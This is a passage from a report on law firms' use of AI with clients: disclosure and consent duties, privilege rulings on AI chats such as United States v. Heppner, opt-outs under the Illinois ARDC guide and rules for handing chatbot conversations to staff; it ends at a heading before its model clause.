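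Automation could make clients more or less candid, and candour matters most for the outcome of a case. A client who thinks nobody reads her messages may leave out details, or save them for a phone call that never happens. But some people find it easier to tell software something embarrassing. Schneiders and colleagues cite health research suggesting that the anonymity of chatbots suits sensitive subjects, although people were less keen to use them for severe conditions. Clients aren't anonymous to their law firm, so this advantage may be smaller for them.

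A firm can gather its own evidence by introducing automated updates for a randomly chosen half of its new clients and comparing the two groups. Complaints alone are usually too rare to show a difference. If 4% of clients normally complain and automation cuts this to 2%, the firm would need about 1,100 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Smaller firms can count more frequent events, such as calls from clients asking for news that the firm has already sent them.

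Lawyers can measure candour by recording each important fact that a client could have told them but that they learned from the other side or a document. In the cyclist's case, this might be an old wrist injury that first appears in the insurer's medical report. If such surprises are more common among clients who receive automated updates, those clients may be telling the firm less, even if they rate its messages highly.

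## Telling clients about AI and protecting what they say

A cyclist deciding whether to tell her lawyer about an old wrist injury may want to know who will read her message and whether the other side could ever see it. Her lawyer has three separate duties to tell her about AI, which firms easily confuse. She can't learn from a label on the chat window that AI drafts her lawyer's letters, and a sentence about AI in her engagement letter doesn't show that she accepted any risk.

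| Duty | When it applies | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Say that a chatbot is not a person | Whenever someone could mistake it for one | Binding: Rule 7.1 and some statutes. Advisory: ethics opinions |
| Tell the client that AI helps with her matter | When she asks, when an agreement requires it, or when it affects the fee or an important decision | Binding: Rule 1.4. Advisory: Opinion 512's reading of it |
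| Get her informed consent | Before her information goes into a tool that might reveal it to others | Binding: Rule 1.6. Advisory: Opinion 512's reading of it |

### Saying that a chatbot is not a person

Rule 7.1 applies to chatbots that answer existing clients as well as those that handle intake. Some legislatures have also passed disclosure laws for businesses in general.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people are told they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. In 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying parts of the Act, including the duty to mark AI-generated content, but not the duty to identify chatbots.

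A provider is a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A French law firm that buys a standard chatbot may have no direct duty under this provision, but a firm that commissions one and puts it into service under its own name may count as the provider. Article 50 doesn't require either firm to tell a client that AI drafted a letter to her, because its disclosure rule for AI-written text covers only text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

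The United States has no general federal equivalent, and the state laws differ:

- Maine forbids businesses to use a chatbot in a way that could make a reasonable consumer think it is human, unless they clearly disclose that it isn't.
- Utah requires a business to disclose that it is using generative AI in a consumer transaction if the consumer clearly asks. A stricter rule requires disclosure without a question, but it covers occupations licensed through the state's Department of Commerce, and Utah's lawyers are not among them.
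- California forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase.

None of these laws was written with law firms in mind. In some states, courts apply consumer-protection statutes only to the business side of legal practice, such as advertising and billing. There, the statutes probably cover an intake chatbot but may not cover one that answers a client's questions about her claim. The laws also change quickly. For example, Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 AI Act, which names legal services, before the act took effect. A firm can avoid most of these uncertainties by having its AI open every conversation with "I'm an AI system, not a person."

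### Telling a client that AI helps with her matter

Opinion 512 requires lawyers to tell clients about their use of AI only in some situations. Under the opinion, a lawyer must disclose the use if the client asks, or if the engagement agreement or the client's own guidelines require it. The lawyer must also disclose it without being asked when AI affects the fee or when its output will influence a significant decision. In other cases, whether to disclose depends on how important the tool is to the task, how important the task is to the case, how the tool handles the client's information, and whether knowing about it would change the client's confidence in the work.

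The cyclist's lawyer does not need to mention that AI corrected the grammar in a letter. But if the lawyer relies on a model's estimate of a jury award when recommending the $60,000 offer, the lawyer should tell the cyclist. The committee reasoned that clients would want to know whether their lawyer is exercising independent judgement or deferring to the software.

This test fits automated messages less well because the committee was mainly considering tools that lawyers use in their own work. A routine reminder may not influence a significant decision. But telling a client that nobody checked the date gives her a reason to compare it with her appointment card, which she wouldn't have if she assumed a paralegal had checked it. This is a good reason to label automated messages even where no rule clearly requires it, although AI labels reduced trust in the experiments described earlier.

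### When the client must agree

Under Opinion 512, a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before entering information about the client's case into an AI tool that learns from what users enter, because the tool might reveal that information in an answer to somebody else. The risk exists even if only one firm uses the tool, since a colleague on another matter could receive the information and pass it on without recognising it. The Model Rules define informed consent as agreement given after the lawyer has adequately explained the material risks and the reasonable alternatives.

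The lawyer has to explain why the tool is worth using, what kinds of information it will receive, how likely others are to see that information, and how they might use it against the client. The committee expressly rejected boilerplate in an engagement letter as a substitute for this explanation. A client who reads only that the firm "may use AI" doesn't know enough to weigh the risk.

Florida's bar recommends obtaining informed consent before using a third party's generative AI program if that would involve disclosing confidential information, according to a passage quoted in Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice*. Florida's test depends on whether information leaves the firm, while the ABA's depends on whether the tool might reveal it later. If a vendor has promised not to train on the firm's data or disclose it, the lawyer may not need consent under the ABA's test,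 but someone at the firm has to check the contract for those terms.

### Rewriting a Texas clause

Many firms start from a model clause. The State Bar of Texas's *Sample AI Disclosures for Attorney-Client Contracts* (2025) offers three, all advisory. In each, the firm tells the client that it may use AI for tasks such as research and drafting, under a lawyer's supervision. In the second, the firm also promises not to put identifiable client information into a system that stores it or uses it for training, unless the system is in "a private or secure environment". The third omits that promise and commits the firm only to following its ethical and data protection duties.

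The bar presents the clauses as disclosures and advises lawyers to adapt them and be ready for questions. They are adequate as disclosures, since a client who reads one at least knows that she can ask. But none would be enough for informed consent to a risky tool, because the client would not learn which information the tool receives, who else might see it, what harm could follow or what the firm would do instead. The promise in the second clause is also hard for her to assess, because she can't tell what the firm considers private or secure.

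The clauses could also mislead a client who receives automated messages. She may take "attorney supervision" to mean that a lawyer reads everything before she does. A firm that follows the divisions suggested earlier could rewrite the second clause like this:

> We use AI for some of the messages we send you. It sends appointment reminders and receipts without anyone checking each one, and we mark these "Automated". It also drafts some letters and answers about your case. Your lawyer, Maria Lopez, reads and approves every answer that contains legal advice, and a paralegal checks court dates against the court's notice. Ms Lopez will speak to you herself about settlement offers and court decisions. The AI system receives your contact details, your messages and the parts of your file that it needs. The company that runs it may not train its models on this information or share it for its own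 purposes. If a message looks wrong, please call Ms Lopez on this number before acting on it.

This clause is useful only if it is true, so if the firm later changes vendors or lets the system answer legal questions by itself, it has to update the clause and tell existing clients.

The new version is still a disclosure, so if the vendor did train on clients' messages, the lawyer would need a separate conversation with the cyclist to ask for her consent. The lawyer could explain that details of her medical history might conceivably appear in the tool's answer to somebody else, that drafting without the tool would take a day longer, and that she is free to refuse. A dated note of her reply would be much better evidence of consent than her signature at the end of an eight-page contract.

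### Recording calls with AI

In its advisory Formal Opinion 2025-6, the New York City Bar Association addressed AI tools that record, transcribe and summarise client conversations. Diaz and Forbes (2026) write in *Ethical ramifications of using AI in attorney-client conversations* that the opinion is dated 22 December 2025 and that the bar compared these tools to older ways of recording a client.

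New York law generally lets one person in a conversation record it secretly, but MyShingle's *NYSBA Weighs In on AI Call Recording* (2025) explains that the bar requires lawyers to get the client's consent first. Statutes in some states, including California and Florida, generally require everyone's consent, so a New York lawyer also has to consider where the client is. If the cyclist's sister joins the call, the lawyer should ask for her consent too.

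Besides consent, Ezel's *NYC Bar Formal Opinion 2025-6*, a vendor's summary of the opinion, lists checking the output for accuracy, protecting confidentiality, considering privilege, and training and supervising staff. The accuracy check matters because a small transcription error can mislead a lawyer. Suppose the cyclist is asked whether she was riding without lights and says, "No, I had them on." If the tool keeps only the "No" and misreads it, the summary may record that she had no lights, and a lawyer who relies on it months later may undervalue her claim.

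The main objection to recording is that people talk differently when they know they are being recorded. 2Civility warns that lawyers may hesitate to test theories aloud or admit weaknesses in a case, and that clients may hold back sensitive details. The North Carolina Bar Association (2026) points to warnings from law firms and other bars about waived privilege, retention and invented content. Getting consent doesn't solve the candour problem, because a client can agree to a recording and still say less.

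A lawyer who leaves note-taking to an AI tool can listen more closely, and a client in pain may welcome a written summary. A firm can get much of this benefit by recording only the parts of a call that gather facts or explain next steps. The lawyer can switch the tool off before discussing the weaknesses of the case, and should offer to do so when the client becomes hesitant. The firm should ask for consent before the tool joins the call, and explain what the tool produces, where the firm stores this material and when it deletes it.

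### Who can demand the record

A lawyer's handwritten note of a call might fill half a page, but an AI tool can leave a full transcript, a summary and another copy on the vendor's servers. An opponent may request all of these if no protection applies. Susskind (2026) writes in *Discoverability of AI Data* that courts are treating AI records like other electronic records, so the usual tests of relevance and proportionality apply.

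Those tests led to opposite results in two rulings in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. A judge ordered OpenAI to produce millions of ChatGPT logs, reasoning that they were relevant and that anonymisation and a protective order would reduce the harm to privacy. The same judge refused to make the New York Times produce records of its own AI use, finding them irrelevant to the central issue. The court also estimated that the newspaper would need more than 1,300 hours to review over 80,000 entries, and that checking them for privileged material would alone cost over $1 million.

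Deleting old records leaves a firm with less to review and less to lose in a data breach, but parties generally have to preserve relevant evidence once they expect litigation, which in an injury case may be from the first day. Susskind advises lawyers to mention AI chat histories in the letters that tell clients what to preserve. The cyclist's letter should therefore cover her own ChatGPT conversations about the accident, and the firm should make sure its vendor doesn't delete her intake chat after 30 days by default.

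### United States v. Heppner

A client's AI chats may be protected in two ways. Attorney-client privilege applies only if lawyer and client communicate in confidence for the purpose of legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation. Work-product protection is harder to lose than privilege, according to Security Boulevard's *Perry Machine and the Case of the Privileged Prompt* (2026), because it can survive disclosure to a third party who is unlikely to pass the material to an opponent.

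Bradley Heppner, an executive under investigation for fraud, had lawyers but used Anthropic's chatbot Claude on his own initiative to prepare his defence. He entered information he had learned from his lawyers and later shared the results with them. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the conversations, and prosecutors asked the court for permission to read them. In *United States v. Heppner*, the first known ruling on the question, Rakoff (2026) held that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied.

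The judge found three problems with the claim of privilege. First, Claude was not a lawyer. Second, the conversations were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to train on them and disclose them to third parties, including government authorities. Third, Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from his lawyers, since they had not asked him to use it. The judge thought this third point was closer than the others. Sending the documents to the lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged.

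The work-product claim failed because Heppner's lawyers had not directed the work and the documents did not reflect their strategy at the time.

The most important point for ordinary clients is in a footnote, where Rakoff wrote that even if Heppner had entered some privileged information, he had waived the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic. On this reasoning, the person in the JUSTICE survey who pasted in a lawyer's email and asked for "normal person language" could have lost privilege over that email in an American court.

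Bridget Mary McCormack, a former chief justice of Michigan, and Shlomo Klapper, who founded an AI company for courts, argue that the ruling treats software as a person. They compare Claude to a word processor that stores documents online. Such a service can also access its users' files, but courts have not treated that as disclosure. Claude cannot testify or decide to betray a secret, so in their view Heppner had not disclosed anything to anyone. *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor* (Langan, Herrera and Nugent, 2026) sets out McCormack and Klapper's argument and replies to it.

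Langan and colleagues answer that an online word processor doesn't train on a user's document and then generate text for other people, as a language model might. Researchers have extracted passages of training data from several language models, so a distinctive fact typed by one user might reappear for another. Langan and colleagues accept that the risk may be tiny. Their argument applies mainly to services that train on users' chats, which suggests that courts should look at each service's terms rather than at AI in general.

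### Rulings that protect AI chats

Other courts have protected parties' AI chats, mainly as work product. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a federal judge in Michigan ruled that a woman representing herself did not have to hand over her ChatGPT material. The judge called AI programs "tools, not persons" and found that using one did not disclose the material to her opponent. A federal court in Colorado took a similar view in *Morgan v. V2X*, but made the plaintiff name any AI tool that had received confidential information.

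The cyclist has a lawyer, so the June 2026 ruling in *Tate Group Automotive v. Legacy Automotive Capital* is closer to her position. *When Your Litigation Team Uses ChatGPT* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first to apply the doctrine to a represented party in an ordinary commercial case. The Texas Business Court relied on a state rule that protects material prepared "by or for a party", which includes a party who isn't a lawyer. The company still had to disclose the discovery materials it had shared with ChatGPT and produce some pages that were not work product, according to Foley & Lardner's *Texas Business Court Weighs In on Discoverability of AI Prompts* (2026).

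A day later, in *Assini v. Hayward*, a New York state judge blocked a subpoena to OpenAI for a self-represented man's entire ChatGPT account. The judge considered it reasonable to expect "some privacy and confidentiality" from such tools.

Foley & Lardner presents the Texas ruling as a rejection of *Heppner*, while Lee and colleagues attribute the different outcomes mostly to different circumstances. Lee and colleagues are largely right about work product, because civil rules protect what parties prepare for themselves and Judge Rakoff applied a narrower test from criminal cases in *Heppner*. But *Assini* and *Heppner* conflict on whether people can reasonably expect their conversations with a public chatbot to stay confidential. That expectation is essential to privilege. None of these civil rulings squarely holds that a represented client's chat with a public chatbot is a privileged communication.

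Not every chat about a dispute counts as work product. Crowell & Moring's *Crowell Tracker of Court Rulings on Legal Privilege and Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a federal court in Florida rejected a party's claim that all its AI conversations were protected. The party has to show, document by document, that it prepared the material in anticipation of litigation. The cyclist will struggle to show that if she asks ChatGPT how long a broken wrist takes to heal, but she has a better chance with a timeline she drafts for her claim.

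In *Munir* (2025), quoted in Charlotin's *AI Privilege*, the UK's Upper Tribunal observed that putting client letters into an open AI tool such as ChatGPT places them in the public domain, breaches confidentiality and waives privilege, whereas closed tools such as Microsoft Copilot do not carry these risks. The tribunal was addressing lawyers' use of AI, but its reasoning about privilege could also be used against a client who puts such letters into an open tool.

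### Is a law firm's own chatbot safer?

A chatbot supplied by the firm has a much better claim to privilege than the one Heppner used.

| Requirement | Heppner's chats with Claude | A client's chats with the firm's chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Communication between client and lawyer | Claude was not his lawyer, and his lawyers hadn't asked him to use it | The client is writing to the firm, which uses software to receive her messages |
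| Confidentiality | The privacy policy allowed training and disclosure | It depends on the firm's contract with the vendor and on who can open the chats |
| Purpose of legal advice | He acted on his own initiative | It is clear if a lawyer uses her answers to advise her, and doubtful if she is only booking an appointment |

Judge Rakoff left this argument open. He wrote that if Heppner's lawyers had directed Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have functioned like a professional acting as the lawyers' agent. Courts already extend privilege to some accountants and other experts who help lawyers advise clients.

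But that remark did not decide the case, and a private tool doesn't solve every problem in *Heppner*. King & Spalding point out that the judge's first reason, that Claude is not a lawyer, doesn't depend on whether the tool is public. Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning applies to some business services that let non-lawyers ask legal questions. It suggests setting up legal chatbots as agents of counsel under a lawyer's oversight. It would be easier to prove that a chatbot is counsel's agent if it collects facts for a lawyer than if it answers legal questions without a lawyer reviewing the conversation.

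The easiest safeguard for a firm to improve is its contract with the AI vendor. In *Morgan*, the court barred parties from putting confidential material into an AI service unless the contract prohibited the provider from training on the material, let it disclose the material only as necessary, and required it to allow deletion. The court set these conditions for documents exchanged in a lawsuit, not for preserving privilege, but a firm could reasonably demand at least as much for its clients' messages.

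A firm's disclaimers can weaken a claim of privilege. Rakoff noted that Claude disclaims giving legal advice. A law firm's chatbot that opens with "This chat is not for legal advice, and please don't send confidential information" lets an opponent argue that the conversation was neither for legal advice nor confidential. Firms use such wording at intake to avoid creating a lawyer-client relationship by accident, but privilege can generally cover a person who consults a lawyer about hiring them. A better opening for the cyclist would be: "I'm an AI system. I can't advise you, but our lawyers will read your answers in confidence to decide whether we can help. We don't act for you yet." The firm should still complete the conflict check before taking her full account.

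### Restricting a client's own use of AI

Even if a firm's chatbot is secure, a client can paste her lawyer's settlement advice into ChatGPT. Some lawyers want engagement agreements to forbid this, and ABA Formal Opinion 523 partly supports them.

The opinion, issued on 20 May 2026, is advisory. It interprets Rule 1.16(b)(5), which lets a lawyer withdraw if the client substantially fails to meet an obligation regarding the lawyer's services after a reasonable warning. Most such obligations concern payment. *ABA opinion addresses client rules in engagement letters* (Olson, 2026) reports that the committee also allowed agreements in which clients promise not to record conversations with the lawyer, discuss the representation on social media while it lasts, or speak publicly about the matter without consulting the lawyer first. Lawyers may not make clients promise to accept a recommended settlement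 or never to file a disciplinary complaint.

Two Boston lawyers told Olson they were surprised the opinion did not deal more directly with clients' use of AI. One of them, Jessica Gray Kelly, suggested a clause that warns clients not to use their own AI tools for the case and allows the lawyer to withdraw if they insist. The committee did not propose this clause, but its reasoning gives the proposal some support. The committee accepted limits on public statements partly because such statements may undermine privilege, and pasting legal advice into a public chatbot could do the same.

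The argument supports a narrow clause better than a complete ban. A client who asks a chatbot what "comparative negligence" means hasn't revealed her lawyer's advice. The other Boston lawyer, Richard Rosensweig, noted that the privilege is the client's to waive, even if waiving it makes the lawyer's job very difficult. Gray Kelly's rule of thumb is that a clause that goes beyond the withdrawal rule should protect the client rather than the lawyer. A complete ban would also protect the lawyer, because it would stop the cyclist from using AI to check whether her lawyer had made a mistake.

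A clause in her engagement letter could read: "Please don't put our letters, emails or notes of our calls into ChatGPT or similar tools. The other side might then be able to demand them. If something we send is hard to follow, tell us and we'll explain it. If you have already used an AI tool for your case, let us know and don't delete the chat." The lawyer should also discuss it with her, since a client worried about a medical bill late at night is unlikely to reread the letter.

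A lawyer should withdraw only as a last resort. A client who pastes one letter into an AI tool, apologises and stops has hardly failed "substantially" in her obligations. If a tenant keeps doing it in the week before her eviction hearing, her lawyer may need the court's permission to withdraw, and losing her lawyer could harm her far more than the disclosure.

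## Opting out of AI and reaching a person

A cyclist who agrees to keep her lawyer's letters out of ChatGPT may want the firm to limit its own use of AI in return. She might object to having her medical records in the firm's AI system. Or she might not mind that, but be tired of typing questions to a chatbot when she wants to talk to a person. A firm needs a separate opt-out for each objection, because neither opt-out covers everything the other does.

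| What the firm does | If she opts out of AI processing her data | If she opts out of dealing with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A language model summarises her medical records for her lawyer | Stops | Continues |
| A language model answers her questions about her claim | Stops | Stops |
| A scripted chatbot answers the same questions | Usually continues, because most clauses cover only generative AI | Stops |
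| AI drafts a letter that her lawyer approves | Stops | Depends on the wording |

Many standard clauses give clients neither a way to refuse AI nor a route to a person. The three samples from the State Bar of Texas disclose the use of AI but include neither. The American law firm Koley Jessen states in its litigation terms that it is authorised to use AI and invites clients to contact the firm with questions, but clients have no stated right to refuse.

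### The Illinois guide

The most detailed American model comes from the Illinois ARDC, the state's disciplinary commission for lawyers. In October 2025 it published a guide to using AI, which includes a sample client notice, staff policy and consent form. The guide is not binding and sets no practice standards. If it conflicts with the Illinois Supreme Court's AI policy, the court's policy prevails. According to 2Civility, the commission wrote the guide mainly for lawyers in solo and small firms, who may have nobody else to advise them on new technology.

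The Illinois ARDC's *Sample Notice of Artificial Intelligence Practices* divides a firm's use of generative AI into three kinds:

- System-wide processing happens inside tools that the whole firm uses, such as document management, email filtering, cybersecurity and automated billing.
- De-identified processing helps with a task without any personal or confidential information, as when a lawyer asks a model how to structure a letter about a wrist injury.
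- Confidential processing puts such information into the tool, as when a paralegal uploads the cyclist's witness statement for a summary.

A client can write to the firm to opt out of confidential processing and of de-identified processing that relates directly to her active matter, but she can't opt out of system-wide processing. Except in system-wide processing, the firm needs her informed written consent before anyone enters the kinds of information listed in the Illinois Personal Information Protection Act into an AI tool. She may withdraw that consent at any time and for any reason, but the withdrawal takes effect only from the date the firm receives her notice, so an AI summary of her hospital records made before then stays in the file.

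The guide also shows how a lawyer might match these safeguards to the tool. It sorts AI tools into four classes by level of privacy and security protection, from public tools (the weakest) to enterprise tools (the strongest).

| Information | Public tool | Consumer tool | Business tool | Enterprise tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De-identified | Informed consent | Notice and opt-out | Notice and opt-out | No restriction |
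| Confidential | Never | Informed consent, with security settings switched on | Notice and opt-out | Notice and opt-out |
| Sensitive personal, such as medical records | Never | Never | Informed written consent | Stronger safeguards may replace consent |

The last row matters most in an injury case because medical records make up much of the file. The Illinois ARDC's *Sample Informed Client Consent Form* is a separate document for obtaining the client's consent. The sample policy likewise requires the firm to give its explanation separately from its other paperwork and to let the client ask questions before she agrees.

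The commission acknowledges that some AI features may be impossible to switch off. If a cloud service such as Microsoft 365 builds AI into its basic functions, the AI might process everything the firm stores, including sensitive records. The guide recommends telling clients about this and spending more on protecting the data. This approach is honest, and a firm that promised "no AI" would probably break that promise with its next email software update.

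But a firm could use the exception to prevent clients from opting out of automated communications. The notice doesn't mention chatbots or automated messages, so a firm could describe its reminder system as an "operational tool" and treat it as system-wide processing, which clients can't refuse. The exception exists because a firm can't easily remove one client's documents from an AI-assisted storage system. That reason doesn't apply to a chatbot, which a firm can easily stop from messaging a particular client.

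The Illinois ARDC warns that a client's consent can't replace the lawyer's own checks on a tool, and the same must be true of a client's failure to opt out. An official comment to Illinois's Rule 1.6 also allows a client to require special security measures that the rule itself doesn't demand, so she has some basis for an opt-out even if her engagement letter doesn't provide for one.

### Is there a legal right to a person?

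The UK General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which binds law firms as it does other organisations, gives people a right to human intervention after certain decisions. According to draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the right applies only when a system makes a decision about a person, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and no human is meaningfully involved.

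A chatbot that tells the cyclist her appointment time makes no such decision. An intake system that turns a tenant away from legal aid probably does, because the regulator counts effects on housing and on access to essential services as signs that a decision is significant. A legal aid organisation might reply that its system only applies an income limit set by staff. The guidance gives this argument some support, since under it a payment system that accepts or rejects cards by a fixed rule makes no decision of its own. The argument fails if the software also judges how serious the tenant's housing problem is.

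If the right applies, the tenant must be able to learn how the system reached its decision, give her side, have a person review it and contest the result. The reviewer needs the original facts, any new evidence and the authority to change the outcome. ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) explains that spot checks don't satisfy this duty, because the person affected has to be able to start the review. The organisation has up to one month to act, or three if the request is complex, so a tenant whose hearing is in ten days could lose her home before it does.

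An organisation can avoid the problem by having a person consider each refusal before the applicant receives it, as suggested earlier for intake. The decision is then no longer solely automated, provided the person does more than approve the software's answer. This review is even more important for injured applicants, because the law restricts solely automated decisions based on health data much more tightly, generally allowing them only with explicit consent or a specific legal basis.

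These rules date from 5 February 2026, according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, which describes a move from a general prohibition to a more permissive system with safeguards. The regulator published draft guidance for consultation in March. The EU GDPR keeps the older approach, which forbids such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

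Colorado came close to giving American legal clients something similar. Its AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) covered decisions about legal services, but the state postponed it and then repealed it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), gives people a chance of human review after an adverse decision on matters such as jobs, housing and insurance, but no longer covers legal services. It also excludes routine scheduling and customer service triage. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). Most American clients who want to reach a person therefore depend on what their firm offers.

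### When corporate clients set the rules

Large companies don't depend on an opt-out, because they can write their own terms. Best Law Firms' *The Disconnect in Legal AI Is Real* reports that 39% of companies with revenue above $10 billion have official guidelines on AI for their outside lawyers, while four out of five smaller companies rely on informal communication. Only 1% of the clients surveyed prohibit AI.

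In KPMG's 2026 survey of 468 general counsel and senior legal staff, 82% of general counsel expected law firms to track and share their use of AI, according to Above the Law's *Stat(s) Of The Week* (2026). Yet Warren (2026), in *The great AI disconnect*, reports that 68% of corporate legal professionals did not know whether their outside firms used AI. About three-quarters of both corporate and law-firm respondents thought the firm should raise the subject. If companies with their own legal departments often don't know, an individual client is unlikely to find out without being told.

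Clients can also require more use of AI. Ford's general counsel wrote that the company was looking for firms that use AI and backing away from those that don't (Bloomberg Law, *Firms Aim to Show Clients the AI Way*, 2026). Because one client may forbid a use of AI that another requires, a lawyer who works for both has to know which rule applies before opening a file.

The Illinois sample policy requires the responsible lawyer to check for restrictions before anyone uses AI for a client. These may be in the client's agreement, in data protection law or in rules passed down from the client's own customers. For example, a company that sells to the state of California may have to pass the state's procurement rules on generative AI on to its lawyers. A firm should keep these restrictions in the same system as individual clients' opt-outs. If a ban on AI meeting recorders appears only in the company's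 guidelines, staff may miss it and let a recorder join a call.

### Building an opt-out from automated messages

The firm has to offer the opt-out before the chatbot asks its first question, because people who contact the firm through its website meet the chatbot before they get an engagement letter. The chatbot can open with "I'm an AI system. To deal with a person instead, type PERSON or call this number." The firm should repeat the offer in the engagement letter, at the foot of every automated message, and whenever it starts automating something new.

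The Illinois sample policy requires written notice, but a client who dislikes typing to a machine may well prefer to phone. Any member of staff should be able to take the instruction, record it and send the client a short confirmation. The policy also calls for the firm to record the client's preferences prominently in her file and tell everyone working on the matter. Those steps are enough for staff, but the firm's software also requires a field in the client database that records what she has refused, when, and who took the instruction.

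Every system that can contact a client must check the opt-out field in her record immediately before it sends anything, since staff may have scheduled June's reminder in March, before she opted out. A small firm may have more of these systems than it expects, including a website chatbot, a client portal, a text-reminder service, a phone system and an email assistant. Some vendors' products can't read the firm's database, so staff have to remove the client from them by hand. The firm should ask how to do this before it buys such a product.

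An opt-out can easily leave the client with no messages at all. If the software cancels her reminders, she may miss a medical examination. Each blocked message should instead become a task for a named person, with a deadline. If it is unclear whether she has opted out, the system should hold the message and alert that person.

Opting out of automated messages usually costs little. Suppose the cyclist would have received 40 automated messages in a year, and a paralegal needs three minutes to send each one by hand. The two hours of work would cost $180 at $90 an hour, which most firms could absorb. Opting out of data processing can cost far more. If a paralegal has to read 2,000 pages of records without AI, at a minute a page, the reading takes about 33 hours and costs $3,000. A client who pays by the hour should see an estimate like this before she decides. The firm can also offer her a partial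 opt-out, such as keeping her medical records out of the AI tool but letting it sort her repair invoices.

To test the opt-out, staff can set up a test client who has refused automated messages and take her through a whole matter that includes a weekend enquiry, a moved appointment, a new document in the portal and a missed call. Nothing automated should reach her, and a person should complete every task that replaces a message. The firm should repeat the test whenever a vendor updates its software, because an update can add an AI feature or switch an old one back on.

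### Opt-out, opt-in and free choice

People tend to keep whatever default they are given. If clients have to opt out, nearly all of them will receive automated updates, including some who would have refused if asked. If they have to opt in, few will bother, and the rest will wait for a busy paralegal to call and may complain that they haven't heard from the firm.

The choice between offering an opt-out and asking for consent first depends on whether the client can undo the result. An opt-out is enough protection for automated reminders, because a client who dislikes one can stop the next. The firm should ask before a tool handles her medical details, because she can't retrieve them once they are exposed. The Illinois guide makes roughly the same distinction between confidential and sensitive information.

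A firm can ask clients how they want to receive messages instead of relying on a default. A person should interview each new client anyway, and can add, "Would you like reminders by automatic text, or a call from our office?" The question takes half a minute, and the answer is better evidence of what the client wants than an unticked box. If the client doesn't mind automatic messages, the firm can automate reminders and receipts.

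Whether a client can freely choose to use AI depends on the alternative. Suppose a tenant has a hearing in ten days, and a legal aid organisation tells her that its chatbot can take her details now or a paralegal can phone in three weeks. She will use the chatbot, but the organisation can't infer from this that she wanted to. It is hard to call her consent voluntary, as the Illinois sample policy requires.

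The organisation could fairly reply that it didn't cause the shortage. Everyone waited three weeks before there was a chatbot, so the tenant has gained an option and lost nothing. That holds if the wait for a paralegal stays at three weeks. But if managers move paralegals off the phones because the chatbot handles most enquiries, the wait may grow to five weeks, and people who can't or won't use the chatbot will be worse off than before. The organisation should keep measuring the wait for a person and count any increase as a drawback of the chatbot.

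It is better to rank callers by deadline than to put everyone who refuses the chatbot at the front of the queue. Putting them first would also be unfair, because they would take staff time from people with more urgent problems. Under a deadline ranking, a tenant with a hearing in ten days speaks to a paralegal this week whether or not she used the chatbot. A client with no deadline who prefers a person may lose time waiting, but nothing else.

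### When the system should hand over

Most clients will never opt out of AI, but many will need to reach a person at some point in a conversation. No bar sets response times for these handovers, so the times below are only a starting point for a small firm.

| Trigger | What the system looks for | When a person responds |
|---|---|---|
| A request | Any words that mean "let me talk to someone" | Within 15 minutes in office hours, otherwise early the next working day |
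| Distress | Despair, panic, or talk of harm or danger | Immediately, at any hour |
| A deadline | A hearing, a court paper or a date by which she must act | The same day, and always early enough for her to act |
| A question that needs advice | Anything outside the list of approved answers | By the next working day, or sooner if she is about to act |
| Repeated confusion | The same question twice, or two replies that she rejects | Within an hour in office hours |

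A client who asks for a person should be transferred the first time they ask, without having to give a reason. Some customer service chatbots respond with "I can help with that! What's your question?", which makes a worried client ask again. Repeated confusion should also trigger a transfer, because many people never ask for one. They rephrase the question, get the same paragraph back and give up.

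Broad triggers send some conversations to staff unnecessarily. If a firm has 300 conversations a month and the system hands over a fifth of them, staff receive 60, or about three each working day. At ten minutes each, these take ten hours a month. A firm that finds this too much should add approved answers to common questions before it narrows the triggers for distress or deadlines.

A fixed response time can be useless at night, because a reply at half past nine comes too late for a tenant whose hearing is at nine. Somebody has to be on call for people who are in distress or have a deadline within a day. A larger firm can run a rota. A small firm can share one with other firms or pay an answering service, but it then has to check for conflicts, protect confidentiality and train the people who answer, who are not allowed to give legal advice. A sole practitioner who can arrange none of this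 should have the chatbot tell visitors at the start that nobody will read their messages before morning, and give them a number for emergencies.

When the system hands a conversation to a person, it should tell the client who will reply and by when. "Connecting you to our team" is misleading if the office is closed. The system should then stop answering until that person hands the conversation back, or the client may receive conflicting replies from a paralegal and the chatbot.

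The person taking over needs to see, on one screen:

- the reason for the handover and any deadline;
- the full conversation, with the client's latest message first;
- anything the system has told or promised her;
- the relevant part of her file, including her opt-outs;
- how and when it is safe to contact her, which matters if she lives with someone she fears.

A summary speeds up the handover, but the model that wrote it may have misunderstood the client. Colorado's new law doesn't apply to legal services, but its definition of meaningful human review is a good standard here. It requires a trained person who has the authority to override the system, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". In a handover, the primary evidence is what the client wrote. A person who can only repeat the chatbot's reply gives the client no further help.

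### A model clause and one client's opt-out

A clause for a small injury firm could read:

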